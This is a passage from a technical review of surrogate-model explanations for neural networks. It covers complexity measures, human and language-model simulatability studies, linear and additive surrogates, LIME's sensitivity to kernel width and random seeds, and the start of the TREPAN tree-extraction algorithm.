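Testing readers takes time and money, so most researchers instead use a complexity measure, a number that stands in for difficulty of understanding. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) use such a measure to define an explanation in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*. They collected 54 people's preferences among 100 recipes, trained networks on them, and approximated the networks with logic programs. Each rule assigns a penalty to some feature of a recipe, and the program predicts that the person will prefer the recipe with the lower total penalty.

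Their definition has two parts. Let G be the surrogate class, A a region of inputs, L(g, f, A) the error of g on that region, and Ω(g) the complexity of g, such as its number of rules. Then g is an approximation of f on A if

L(g, f, A) ≤ inf L(g′, f, A) + ε

where the infimum (inf) is the lowest error that functions g′ in G can reach or get arbitrarily close to. An approximation is an explanation if, in addition, Ω(g) ≤ κ. The researcher chooses the tolerance ε and the complexity limit κ.

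The two requirements should be kept separate, but the error requirement compares g only with the other members of G, so g can meet it and still approximate f poorly. For example, if G contains only straight lines, the flat line fitted to |x| counts as an explanation even with ε = 0, although its R² fidelity is 0.

The choice of G can also determine whether a given function counts as an explanation. The best quadratic approximation to |x| has D = 0.0052. If G is the set of quadratics, this function counts as an explanation. If G is the set of all polynomials, the infimum of D is zero, because polynomials can approximate |x| arbitrarily closely. With ε = 0.002, the quadratic then fails, and if κ allows only degree two, |x| has no explanation in G. Using the same fixed error limit for every class would avoid both results.

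### A ReLU network as universal interpreter

Dong and colleagues set such a limit in *How to Explain Neural Networks*. They call g an interpretation of f if g is explainable and |f(x) − g(x)| < δ for every input x. This error condition is strict enough that D is below δ² for every weighting distribution p, so nobody has to choose one. They call a model explainable if we can know the global effect of each parameter on the output. By this standard, they count linear and piecewise linear models as explainable and deep networks in general as black boxes.

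Dong and colleagues propose using a fully connected ReLU network as a universal interpreter for other networks, because a network made of ReLU units is piecewise linear. In a fully connected network, every unit receives all the outputs of the layer before it.

Each piece is readable because its output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A ReLU unit is active when its sum is positive, and as long as the same units stay active, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds. The network for |x| has two such pieces, x and −x. For the network with ten inputs and 11,301 weights and biases, a piece has ten slopes and a constant, and a reader can see from these eleven numbers what each input does within that piece.

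The difficulty is the number of pieces. If each activation function has k straight segments and the network has n hidden units, there are up to kⁿ combinations of active segments, and Dong and colleagues give the time needed to scan them all as O(kⁿ). A network with 200 ReLU units has up to 2²⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Most of these may never occur, but some networks have exponentially many pieces. For example, two ReLU units can compute |2x − 1|, which folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretches it back to full length. Each further such layer doubles the number of pieces. Ten layers with 20 hidden units in total give 1,024 pieces, and twenty layers with 40 units give more than a million.

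Dong and colleagues concede much of this. Since nobody can list all the pieces, their method finds the piece for one input at a time, and they call the result a "lazy explainable model". The reader learns the correct slopes for that input, but not how far the piece extends or what happens beyond it. Their definition of explainable requires global knowledge, which this method does not provide.

They also rebuild the network as a single layer in which each unit represents one flat section of the decision boundary. For telling T-shirts from trousers in small photographs, five units matched the original network's accuracy of 99.80 per cent. This is a real reduction, but each unit has a coefficient for each of 784 pixels, so the layer still contains nearly 4,000 numbers. When an input produces a pattern that did not occur in the training data, the method has to use the original network instead.

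To test the universal interpreter, Dong and colleagues trained a ReLU network to imitate LeNet, an early network for recognising images. Both networks gave the same class for 92.82 per cent of test images of clothing. Their definition requires a classifier's interpreter to give the same class as the classifier on every input, so this one does not satisfy it. They describe the scheme as preliminary and say that precise matches are hard to obtain this way. The interpreter also has 320 hidden units and 218,058 weights and biases, so even if it had matched LeNet perfectly, a person who wanted to know how LeNet classifies an image would still have had to work out how the interpreter does.

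In their experiments with curved activation functions, closer approximations were harder to understand. They replaced each sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, with straight segments. On the clothing images, increasing the number of segments from two to five raised accuracy from 86.73 per cent to 88.51 per cent, compared with 88.44 per cent for the original network. The same change raised the upper limit on the number of linear pieces from about 10⁹⁶ to about 10²²⁴ for the network's 320 hidden units.

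A simple form is not enough either. The quadratic fitted to |x| has only two coefficients, but it makes every task harder for anyone who knows what an absolute value is. To evaluate |x| at x = −0.3, a reader just drops the minus sign and gets 0.3. Evaluating the quadratic there requires squaring, multiplying and adding, and gives 0.27. The quadratic's slope is also wrong almost everywhere.

### Complexity measures depend on the vocabulary

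Counting coefficients favours the quadratic only because the language of polynomials has no term for absolute value. All the usual complexity measures depend in this way on the language used to write the function. For example, suppose a function takes ten inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if at least five of them are 1. It can be written as the formula x₁ + … + x₁₀ ≥ 5, but a decision tree that checks one input at a time needs 462 leaves (the end points where it gives an answer), even if it stops as soon as it has found five ones or six zeros.

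| Complexity measure | As a formula | As a decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 10 terms and a threshold | 462 leaves |
| Longest path | One comparison | 10 questions |
| Operations for one output | 9 additions and 1 comparison | 5 to 10 questions, 8.3 on average |
| Description length | One line | 461 questions and their order |

The tree is very large by number of leaves, with 462, but using it for one input takes at most ten questions, which is no more work than using the formula. Tree regularisation, the training penalty discussed in *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, uses the average number of questions. That average is 8.3 here, so the tree looks moderately simple by this measure, although no one could take in all its leaves at once. A reader who wants to predict one output therefore needs a different measure from a reader who wants to know what the function does in general.

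Restricting the tree to depth four would make it readable but inaccurate. If all input combinations are equally likely, the best such tree agrees with the function on 75 per cent of them, compared with 62 per cent for always answering 1. Someone who saw only this tree might conclude that just four of the inputs matter, although the function treats all ten alike.

Some functions can be written as a short decision tree but have no short formula. For example, a tree needs only two comparisons to output 1 when x is between 0.3 and 0.6 and 0 otherwise, but no polynomial computes this function exactly. The choice of surrogate class therefore determines which functions look simple.

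Description length, the length of the shortest description of a function in a given language, can be used to compare trees with formulas, since a general programming language can express both. Switching to another such language changes the length by at most the size of a translator between them, but the translator may be longer than the descriptions being compared, so the choice of language can still affect which function counts as simpler. Short descriptions can also be hard to use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard good explanations as compressed descriptions, but point out that compressing a file into a zip archive doesn't generally make it easier to understand.

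The folding network shows why. A list of its 1,024 pieces is long, but its shortest description is a single instruction to replace x with |2x − 1| ten times. Starting from x = 0.3, this gives 0.2. Starting from 0.3001, it gives about 0.3, because each fold doubles the difference between the two values. A reader who knows the instruction knows exactly what the network does, but still has to run it to predict the effect of a small change.

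Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) tested how much the choice of measure matters in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*. They trained 500 decision trees on each of three datasets and 250 neural networks on a fourth, and approximated each network with small local trees. They compared four measures of a tree's simplicity: the number of nodes, the average path length, the number of features in the whole tree and the average number of features on a path. The model that was simplest by one measure could rank far down by another.

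### What readers can do with simple models

Lage and colleagues chose between decision trees by measuring how long people took to work out a tree's output for a given input. An algorithm used these times to choose which tree to test next. It selected a tree with the fewest nodes and shortest paths for data about edible and poisonous mushrooms, and one with the fewest features for census data. A researcher who had fixed one of these measures in advance would have chosen a tree that people take longer to use for one of the two datasets.

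The readers in this experiment were machine learning researchers, who already know how to follow a tree. In an earlier pilot with online workers, response times varied so much between people that the method was too expensive to use. The experiment also measured how quickly readers followed a tree, which may not be what a user of the tree needs. Lage and colleagues cite a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones.

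*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested how the presentation of a model affects how well people understand it. In the first experiment, 1,250 people in the United States predicted the prices of New York apartments. About 250 of them had no model to help. The rest saw the predictions of a linear model with either two or eight features, and its coefficients were either shown or hidden. For every apartment, the rounded predictions were the same in all four versions, so any difference in what people could do with them came from the presentation.

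Participants studied ten apartments to get used to the model and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but they were no more likely than the others to follow the model when doing so would have helped.

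The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high. People who saw the model's coefficients corrected these errors less than people who saw a black box. Finding errors is one of the main reasons to want a readable model, and this result is evidence against assuming that people who can predict a model's outputs can also find its errors.

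Three further experiments, which brought the total to 3,800 people, suggest that too much information was the cause. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. People who made their own estimate before seeing the model also corrected its errors better than the earlier participants had.

In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst of all the groups at guessing the model's predictions, worse even than those who saw none. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the rest. If the result holds up, showing an untrained reader eight coefficients can be worse than showing none, even though most complexity measures would rate eight coefficients as very simple.

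Fewer features make a model easier to predict, but they may not help people with other tasks. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), participants looked at explanations of different lengths and judged which of two models was more accurate. The estimated effect of the number of features was 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.03 to 0.06, so the study found no evidence that fewer features help people recognise the better model.

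*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack et al., 2019) tested how well people could work out the outputs of decision trees, logistic regressions and small neural networks, and answer "what if" questions about them. People did best with trees and could also follow logistic regressions, but they consistently failed with the largest networks, which suggests that people may struggle to follow models that take more than about 100 operations. The study did not include trees or regressions of that size, so the obstacle may have been the networks' form rather than the number of operations. For comparison, computing one output of the network with 11,301 weights and biases takes 11,100 multiplications.

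These studies support using small models when people need to predict outputs, but they also show that success at prediction does not carry over to other tasks. Most of the models they tested were the ones people wanted to understand, rather than surrogates for another model. A reader who predicts a surrogate g perfectly will still be wrong about f wherever the residual is large, so a test of whether g interprets f should measure how well people predict f.

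### Language models as stand-in readers

Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants, which lets them compare many explanations cheaply. Poché and colleagues, who trace the idea to Hase and Bansal (2020), developed a test of this kind in *ConSim* (2025). A language model reads explanations of a classifier and then predicts the classifier's answers on new texts. *ConSim* cites earlier work in which conclusions drawn from using these models tended to correlate with those of human studies, but it presents the models as an approximation that can motivate human studies and cannot replace them.

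*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, gives strong reasons for caution. It tested four language models as readers, giving them lists of important words, written reasons, or descriptions of concepts the classifier had learned. Explanations improved predictions only slightly for three of the readers, and the pattern reversed for the fourth.

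Readers given no explanation, only the task and the names of the classes, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The classifier got half of the test texts right and half wrong, so a reader that always gave the true answer would score 0.5. The readers who scored above 0.7 must therefore have repeated at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts misled both. On film reviews, the readers gave the true answer almost every time, whatever explanation they had.

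In one case, the task was to say whether a biography belonged to a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. One method described the classifier's concept of a dentist with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry". Another used words such as "professor" and "scholarship", which counted against the dentist class. Readers scored 0.712 on average with either description. Poché and colleagues suggest that the readers mostly solved the classification task themselves and made little use of the explanations. Explanations helped most on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance.

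Hiding the class names removes this shortcut but creates another. When Poché and colleagues replaced the names with neutral labels, the best-scoring explanation only stated which real class each label stood for and contained nothing about how the classifier works. They recommend including this explanation as a baseline and using more test texts on which the classifier is wrong.

A reader may also score higher because it answers more questions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) measures whether a language model's explanation of one answer helps a reader predict its answers to altered questions. In one condition, the overall accuracy of the reader, GPT-4.1, rose from 0.445 to 0.586 after it saw the explanations. However, the share of questions it answered also rose, from 61 to 76 per cent, and its accuracy on those it answered rose only from 0.733 to 0.768.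 About four-fifths of the gain therefore came from answering more questions. In another condition, overall accuracy rose from 0.401 to 0.571 while accuracy on answered questions fell slightly.

There is still little evidence that these stand-ins match people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews how researchers check simulated participants in behavioural research. Some compare the distributions of human and simulated answers, some ask people to tell the two apart, and some only report that the results look plausible. None of these checks would show that the same explanations are difficult for a stand-in and for a person. A language model can read a tree with 462 leaves in seconds, without the overload that probably affected the apartment buyers, so a person may be unable to predict f from g even when the model can. If the model cannot, g may lack the necessary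 information.

### Understanding in principle

Tests with a time limit may be too strict. In *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, Barnett starts from Zachary Lipton's definition, which counts a model as interpretable if a person can step through its procedure and reach the same decision in a reasonable time. Barnett objects that this rules out any procedure that performs better than people, since anyone who could carry it out would perform as well as it does. Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves in a game by trying many possible continuations, would count as uninterpretable, although programmers understand exactly how it works.

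Barnett therefore separates decision simulatability, the ability to reach a model's output by following its steps, from theory simulatability. A model is theory simulatable if a person can study it for a few hours, put the source away, and then run it with a pen, blank paper and as much time as they need. The person can't memorise thousands of weights, so they must have found the rule behind them. The ten-input threshold and the folding network pass this test easily, but a typical trained network fails.

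This test suits a reader who wants to know what kind of procedure a network follows. Barnett thinks that knowing this matters more for safety in the long run than knowing the reasons for particular decisions. The test is less useful to a doctor treating a patient. A person who fully understands tree search still cannot foresee its next move without running it, just as the reader of the folding network could not foresee the effect of changing x. A surrogate may help someone understand the procedure without helping them predict its results, or the reverse.

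This approach assumes that some readable g exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the general form of this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence, within some class of complexity, that has learned to explain the world. The weak form limits this to most of the important behaviour. Alternatively, networks may depend on what they call alien concepts, which people could not understand with any amount of effort or translation.

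They offer the principle as a conjecture, without arguments for its truth, and have not yet defined the class of complexity it refers to. They do argue that research into the mechanisms of networks cannot succeed if even the weak form is false. People can learn new concepts, and a new concept can make a long description short, as "absolute value" does for a reader who knows only polynomials. Whether this works for every concept in a large network is an open question. They suggest the share of variance explained, which for a surrogate is the R² fidelity, as one way to measure "most".

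The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on preventing AI systems from acting against human interests, expects that networks will generally be too complex for people to understand fully. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes explanations in a formal language that may be as long and unreadable as the network itself. These explanations are meant for an algorithm, which uses them to estimate the network's average output, such as the probability that it does something catastrophic.

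In an example from ARC, an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and the explanation establishes that they are independent. If each condition holds once in a million cases, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by running the network on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million.

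The ease condition still applies here, but an algorithm uses the explanation instead of a person. The explanation has to let the algorithm make estimates at least as accurate as it could get from random sampling in the same time, and ARC hopes for much better ones where the network has a lot of structure. ARC also has to rule out explanations that simply state the answer, the weakness Poché and colleagues found when an explanation named the hidden classes. It does this by requiring good estimates on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network. So far, ARC reports progress mainly on simpler problems, such as random networks and trained networks with two layers. If the approach works for large networks, people could use it to estimate how often a network will do something dangerous, but they would still need a readable g to find out what in the input triggers that behavior.

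## Fitting linear and additive surrogates

A linear surrogate is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs:

g(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each input gets a single coefficient, and the coefficients that minimise D solve a set of simple equations.

### The best linear fit

Let g be the linear function with the smallest D, and let r = f − g be its residual. Adding a small multiple t of one input xⱼ to g gives another linear function, and its error is

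D − 2t E[r xⱼ] + t² E[xⱼ²]

where E is the average over inputs drawn from p. If E[r xⱼ] were positive, a small positive t would lower the error. If it were negative, a small negative t would. Since g already has the smallest error, E[r xⱼ] must be zero. Applying the same argument to the constant shows that the average of r is also zero. The residual of the best linear surrogate is therefore uncorrelated with every input.

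Statisticians call these conditions the normal equations. In terms of the coefficients, they are

Σₖ Cov(xⱼ, xₖ) bₖ = Cov(xⱼ, f) for every input j

The covariance, Cov, is the average product of two quantities after subtracting the mean from each. The constant b₀ then makes the mean of g equal to the mean of f.

The surrogate g is the orthogonal projection of f onto the linear functions, which makes it the linear function closest to f. Because r is uncorrelated with every input, it is also uncorrelated with g, so Var(f) = Var(g) + D and the R² fidelity equals Var(g)/Var(f).

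The equations account for correlations between inputs. Suppose the network computes f = x₁, and x₁ and x₂ both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Their covariances with f are 1 and 0.9, so the equations are b₁ + 0.9b₂ = 1 and 0.9b₁ + b₂ = 0.9. The solution is b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0. The surrogate correctly gives x₂ zero weight, even though x₂ is strongly correlated with the output.

The fitted coefficients are sensitive to small errors when two inputs are nearly identical. If the inputs have a correlation of 0.99, covariances of 1 and 0.99 with the output give coefficients of 1 and 0, but covariances of 1 and 1 give about 0.50 for each input. A sampling error of 0.01 in one covariance could therefore halve one coefficient and raise the other from 0 to about 0.50, even though the mean squared difference between the two surrogates is only 0.005. If the inputs are exactly equal, both equations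 reduce to b₁ + b₂ = 1, and any coefficients that sum to 1 fit equally well.

### What the linear surrogate leaves out

*Fidelity Isn't Accuracy* (Eshbaugh, 2025) uses the R² fidelity of a linear surrogate as a "linearity score" for a network. Eshbaugh trained small ReLU networks on three public datasets and one artificial one, then fitted a linear surrogate to each network's outputs. For comparison, he also trained a linear model directly on the data. In the table below, accuracy is R² against the true values. The figures are averages over five runs, except those for the directly trained linear model, which come from one run.

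| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of linear model trained on data | Linear surrogate's accuracy | Linear surrogate's R² fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Concrete strength | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| California house prices | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| x sin(x) plus noise | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The paper's text gives the medical surrogate's accuracy as 0.67, but both results tables give 0.78. The artificial function is symmetric about zero, like |x|, so its best linear fit is flat.

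On every dataset, the surrogate was about as accurate as the linear model trained on the data. The normal equations explain why. Let y be the true value and f the network's output. If the errors, y − f, were correlated with an input, adding a multiple of that input to f would reduce them. A well-trained network leaves little of this correlation, so each input has nearly the same covariance with f as with y. The two linear models therefore have nearly the same normal equations and nearly the same coefficients. This means a linear surrogate's coefficients may reveal little about a network beyond what a linear regression on its training data would show.

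The residual holds what the network learned beyond the linear trend, including nearly all of its advantage over a linear model. Judging by Eshbaugh's figures, the residual appears to contribute to accuracy roughly in proportion to its share of the variance, though he suggests that its contribution may be disproportionately large. On the concrete data, the residual is 34 per cent of the variance of the network's output, and leaving it out lowers accuracy from 0.86 to 0.58, a loss of 32 per cent. The corresponding figures are 30 and 29 per cent on the housing data, and 8 and 10 per cent on the medical data. We would expect this if the network's errors were uncorrelated with both f and g, because the surrogate's accuracy would then equal the network's accuracy multiplied by the surrogate's fidelity.

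A linear surrogate can predict better than a linear model trained directly on the data when the data contain few examples of the outcomes being predicted. In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) studied a network that reads hospital discharge summaries and predicts which of 8,922 diagnosis and procedure codes apply. For each code, they fitted a linear model that predicts the logarithm of the network's probability from the words in the summary. These surrogates had an average AUC of 0.90 for predicting the true codes, compared with 0.91 for the network and 0.60 for a logistic regression trained on the true codes.

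This is probably because many codes are rare. A rare code has few positive examples to learn from, but the network gives a probability for it on every summary. The surrogate did worse than the logistic regression on its top-ranked codes, however. Of the eight codes each ranked highest for a summary, 48 per cent of the surrogate's were correct, compared with 55 per cent of the logistic regression's. Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest checking that the surrogate agrees with the network on a particular case before using it to explain that case.

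### Additive surrogates and interactions

An additive surrogate replaces each straight line with a curve:

g(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + …

A reader can plot an additive surrogate's curve for each input separately and see, for example, that predicted risk is flat up to a certain blood pressure and then rises. With a single input, the surrogate can be any function, so it reproduces |x| exactly.

A common way to fit the curves is to adjust them one at a time. The algorithm subtracts all the other curves from f, averages what is left at each value of xᵢ, and uses that average as the new gᵢ. It cycles through the inputs this way until the curves stop changing. At that point, the residual averages zero at every value of each input, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated with the inputs.

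When the inputs are independent, the solution is simpler. The constant is the mean of f, and each curve is the average output at a given value of xᵢ, minus that mean. These are the first terms of the functional ANOVA decomposition (ANOVA stands for analysis of variance), which writes f as

f = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

with

- f₀ = E[f]
- fᵢ(xᵢ) = E[f | xᵢ] − f₀
- fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = E[f | xᵢ, xⱼ] − f₀ − fᵢ(xᵢ) − fⱼ(xⱼ)

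E[f | xᵢ] is the average output when xᵢ is fixed and the other inputs vary. The interaction term fᵢⱼ is the part of the joint effect of xᵢ and xⱼ that no sum of separate curves can reproduce. Higher terms involve three or more inputs. With independent inputs, all the terms are uncorrelated, so their variances sum to Var(f). The D of the best additive surrogate is then the total variance of the interactions.

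For example, take f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, with both inputs independent and uniform on [−1, 1]. The mean of f is zero. At a fixed x₁, both x₂ and x₁x₂ average to zero, so E[f | x₁] = x₁, and similarly E[f | x₂] = x₂. The best additive surrogate is therefore g = x₁ + x₂, and its residual is the interaction x₁x₂. The variances of the three terms are 1/3, 1/3 and 1/9, which gives

R² = (2/3) / (7/9) = 6/7 ≈ 0.857

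In this surrogate, raising x₁ by 0.1 always raises the output by 0.1. In the network, the same change raises the output by 0.1 × (1 + x₂), which varies from 0 to 0.2. The surrogate has the right average effect but misses how the effect of x₁ depends on x₂. When x₂ = −1, for example, the network's output is −1 whatever x₁ is.

If a network computes f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, an additive surrogate can fit it exactly without an interaction term. The product x₁x₂ is then the same as x₁², so g = x₁ + x₁² + x₂ has an R² of 1. The surrogate's curve for x₁ bends, although the network's response to x₁ is a straight line at any fixed x₂. Moving the squared term to x₂ would fit equally well, so there is no way to tell from the data which curve should bend. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, which never occurs in the data, the network outputs −1 and the surrogate outputs 1.

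An additive surrogate can also fit an interaction closely when the inputs are correlated but not identical. For two normally distributed inputs with correlation ρ, the best additive surrogate of the pure interaction x₁x₂ has an R² of 4ρ²/(1 + ρ²)². This is 0 when the inputs are independent, 0.64 when ρ = 0.5, and 0.99 when ρ = 0.9. A high R² on correlated data is therefore weak evidence that a network treats its inputs separately. Sampling the inputs independently would expose the interaction.

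Comparing linear and additive surrogates would also help explain residuals like Eshbaugh's, which mix curved effects of single inputs with interactions. If an additive surrogate had raised the R² on the concrete data from 0.66 to nearly 1, most of the residual would have come from curved effects, whereas a barely changed R² would have meant that most came from interactions. One can then add the largest pair terms and plot each as a surface or heat map. Ten inputs have 45 pairs, so adding all of them would make g much harder to read.

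In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) trained additive models to imitate a neural network's outputs. They presented the resulting curves, which they call feature shapes, as a description of the network's general behaviour. A feature shape contains more information than a single importance score because it can show where a feature's effect starts, levels off or reverses.

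### How LIME fits a local linear surrogate

If a linear function fits f poorly over the whole range of inputs, it may still fit well near one of them. LIME looks for such a function around a chosen input x. Ribeiro and colleagues define its explanation as the g in the surrogate class that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L is the squared error of g on perturbed copies of x, weighted by their closeness π to x, and Ω is a complexity penalty. For text and images, the algorithm works as follows:

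1. It describes x by features that a person can recognise, such as the words in a message or patches of an image. Each feature has the value 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not.
2. It makes perturbed copies of x by removing random sets of features, which means deleting words or greying out patches.
3. It runs f on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy the weight exp(−distance²/σ²). The kernel width σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance from x.
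5. It selects at most K features and fits their coefficients by weighted least squares.

LIME's penalty Ω is zero for up to K features and infinite for more, so it limits the surrogate to K features. LIME selects them with the lasso, a form of least squares that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and so sets many coefficients to zero. It then solves the same normal equations as before for the selected features, using each copy's weight.

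Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about atheism from those about Christianity with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME gave large coefficients to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier was not a neural network, but LIME would have worked the same way on one.

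### What LIME's coefficients mean

A word's coefficient is roughly the average change in output from adding the word, while other words are included or left out. The coefficients for numerical data are easier to misread. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the standard software, which by default divides each feature's range into four bins with equal shares of the data. To make a perturbed copy, the software picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from that bin. The surrogate's inputs indicate only whether each value falls in the same bin as the original input's value.

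When the kernel width is large, their formula reduces to a simple difference:

coefficient of xⱼ = average f when xⱼ is in the same bin as the input − average f when it is in another bin

The coefficient is the mean output in the input's bin minus the mean output in the other bins, so it is not a slope. Suppose f = x₁ and the data are uniform on [−1, 1], split into four equal bins with means of −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. The coefficient is 0.75 − (−0.25) = 1 for an input in the top bin, about 0.33 in the next bin down, and −1 in the bottom bin, although the slope of f is 1 everywhere. The negative coefficient means that low values of x₁ give lower outputs than other values do, not that raising x₁ would lower the output.

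The number of bins also affects the coefficients. With five bins, an input in the middle bin gets a coefficient of zero, because the outputs in the other bins average to the same value as the output in the middle one. In an experiment by Garreau and von Luxburg, changing from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients for a linear function close to zero. Two inputs that fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, while two almost identical inputs on either side of a boundary can get very different ones.

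The analysis also shows that if f is additive, each feature's coefficient depends only on that feature's own curve, and a feature that f doesn't use gets a coefficient of zero.

### Kernel width and random seeds

Changing the kernel width changes the weighting distribution p, so it can reverse the sign of a coefficient, as happened when Poyiadzi and colleagues shrank the circle. For example, suppose f(x) = x³ − x and all inputs in [−w, w] have equal weight. The normal equations then give a slope of 0.6w² − 1, which is close to −1 for a narrow interval, zero at w ≈ 1.29 and 1.4 at w = 2.

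In an earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg found that the width can affect the surrogate's coefficients even when f is linear. They studied a simplified version of LIME that uses bins but weights samples by their actual distance from the input. For f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ and a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient for x₂ fell to zero, although x₂ matters as much as x₁. In the standard software, the width doesn't affect the coefficients when f is linear, but it can still change their sign when f is nonlinear.

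Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths, partly because all the coefficients shrink to zero when the width is very small. They consider the software's default, √(0.75d) for d features, satisfactory. However, this default makes the explanation much less local than LIME's name suggests. A sample that differs from the input in every bin still has a weight of exp(−2/3), or 0.51, compared with 1 for a sample that shares every bin.

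Researchers have no agreed way to choose the width. *BayLIME* (2020) describes the best available strategy as trying several settings and checking whether the explanations make sense. This risks selecting the explanation that the user already expected. *Green LIME* (2025) still treats the choice as an open question. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that, on a dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants, slightly changing the width can greatly change the coefficients.

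LIME's explanations can also vary with the random seed, because each run draws new perturbed copies. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on the same prediction by a random forest trained on breast cancer data. Each run used 1,000 samples and selected five features, but only three appeared consistently. Requiring a fixed number of features makes this worse, since two features with almost equal effects can swap places after a tiny change in the estimates. Weighting the samples can't remove this noise by itself, and it reduces the effective sample size when most copies receive little weight. Ribeiro and colleagues had cited the weighting as the reason LIME is "fairly robust to sampling noise".

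Running f on more copies reduces the variation between seeds. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients converge as the number of copies grows. The limits depend on the width, so using more copies does not help in choosing the width.

A surrogate can also be stable without being close to f. With enough samples, the flat line fitted to |x| is stable, even though its R² is 0. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) treats high stability as evidence that a linear approximation works well locally. It repeated each LIME explanation with ten seeds and found very consistent coefficients for detecting faults in energy systems. For predicting energy use, the coefficients varied more near the boundaries between building types. A LIME explanation should therefore come with both its R² on fresh perturbed copies and its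 variation across seeds.

### Training a network to suit linear surrogates

One can also train f to be easier to approximate. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb et al., 2019) adds a penalty to the usual training loss. At a training input, the method samples random nearby points, runs the network on them, fits a linear function to the outputs by least squares, and uses the remaining error as the penalty. The normal equations give this fit as a formula, so the training procedure can differentiate the penalty with respect to the network's weights.

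On seven regression datasets, the penalty reduced the error of LIME's local fits by 28 to 97 per cent without a significant loss of accuracy. On housing data, for example, the local error fell from 0.140 to 0.057, while the network's prediction error was 0.14 without the penalty and 0.15 with it. Plumb and colleagues also asked people to use the explanations to raise a predicted house price to a target, changing one feature at a time. Participants needed an average of 8.00 changes with the penalised network and 11.45 with the ordinary one.

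The penalty produces a different f, so it can't help explain a network already in use. It also rewards good linear fits only near the training inputs. The penalised network can still be nonlinear between these regions, in which case a reader would need many local surrogates to understand the whole network.

Nagarajan and Li (2021) later connected local fits with how well a network predicts new data. *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability* gives an upper bound on a network's test error that depends on its training error, the error of its local surrogates, and the complexity of the whole collection of surrogates. This complexity grows as the regions that the surrogates cover overlap less. The bound is therefore low when surrogates fit well over large, overlapping regions, but too loose to be useful when they fit only in tiny, separate ones. For networks trained on several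 small regression tasks, they found fairly large regions in which the local error stayed low, but they say that the bounds become far too large when there are many inputs.

Other researchers have left f unchanged and made the local surrogate more flexible. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports that its method, HF-LIME, had significantly lower local error than LIME on every dataset and classifier tested, including neural networks, and that HF-LIME's explanations varied less. Lower error alone is a weak argument for a more flexible surrogate, because the reader must also be able to use the extra terms.

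## Fitting trees, formulas and programs

Unlike an additive surrogate, a decision tree can express an interaction between two inputs, such as "high cholesterol raises the risk only in patients over 50". The answer to one test determines which test comes next, so the tree can test cholesterol only in patients over 50.

Trees represent slopes poorly because their output is constant within each leaf. A tree that approximates |x| on [−1, 1] needs seven leaves to match the quadratic's R² of 0.9375, and 19 to reach 0.99. Trees are better suited to classifiers and to networks whose output changes abruptly at thresholds.

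### TREPAN

An ordinary tree-learning algorithm divides a fixed set of examples into smaller and smaller groups, so it has to choose the lower tests from very few examples. In the heart-disease experiment, each training set had about 270 records, and four even splits would leave about 17 in each group. TREPAN, the algorithm of Craven and Shavlik, avoids this problem by running the network on new inputs. It works as follows:

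1. It runs the network on the training examples and replaces their labels with the network's classes.
2. It starts with a tree that has a single leaf.
3. It picks the leaf where a further test could improve the tree's fidelity most.
4. If fewer than 1,000 examples reach that leaf, it generates more inputs that would reach it and runs the network on them.
5. It chooses the test that best separates the network's classes, and then tries to improve this test by adding conditions.
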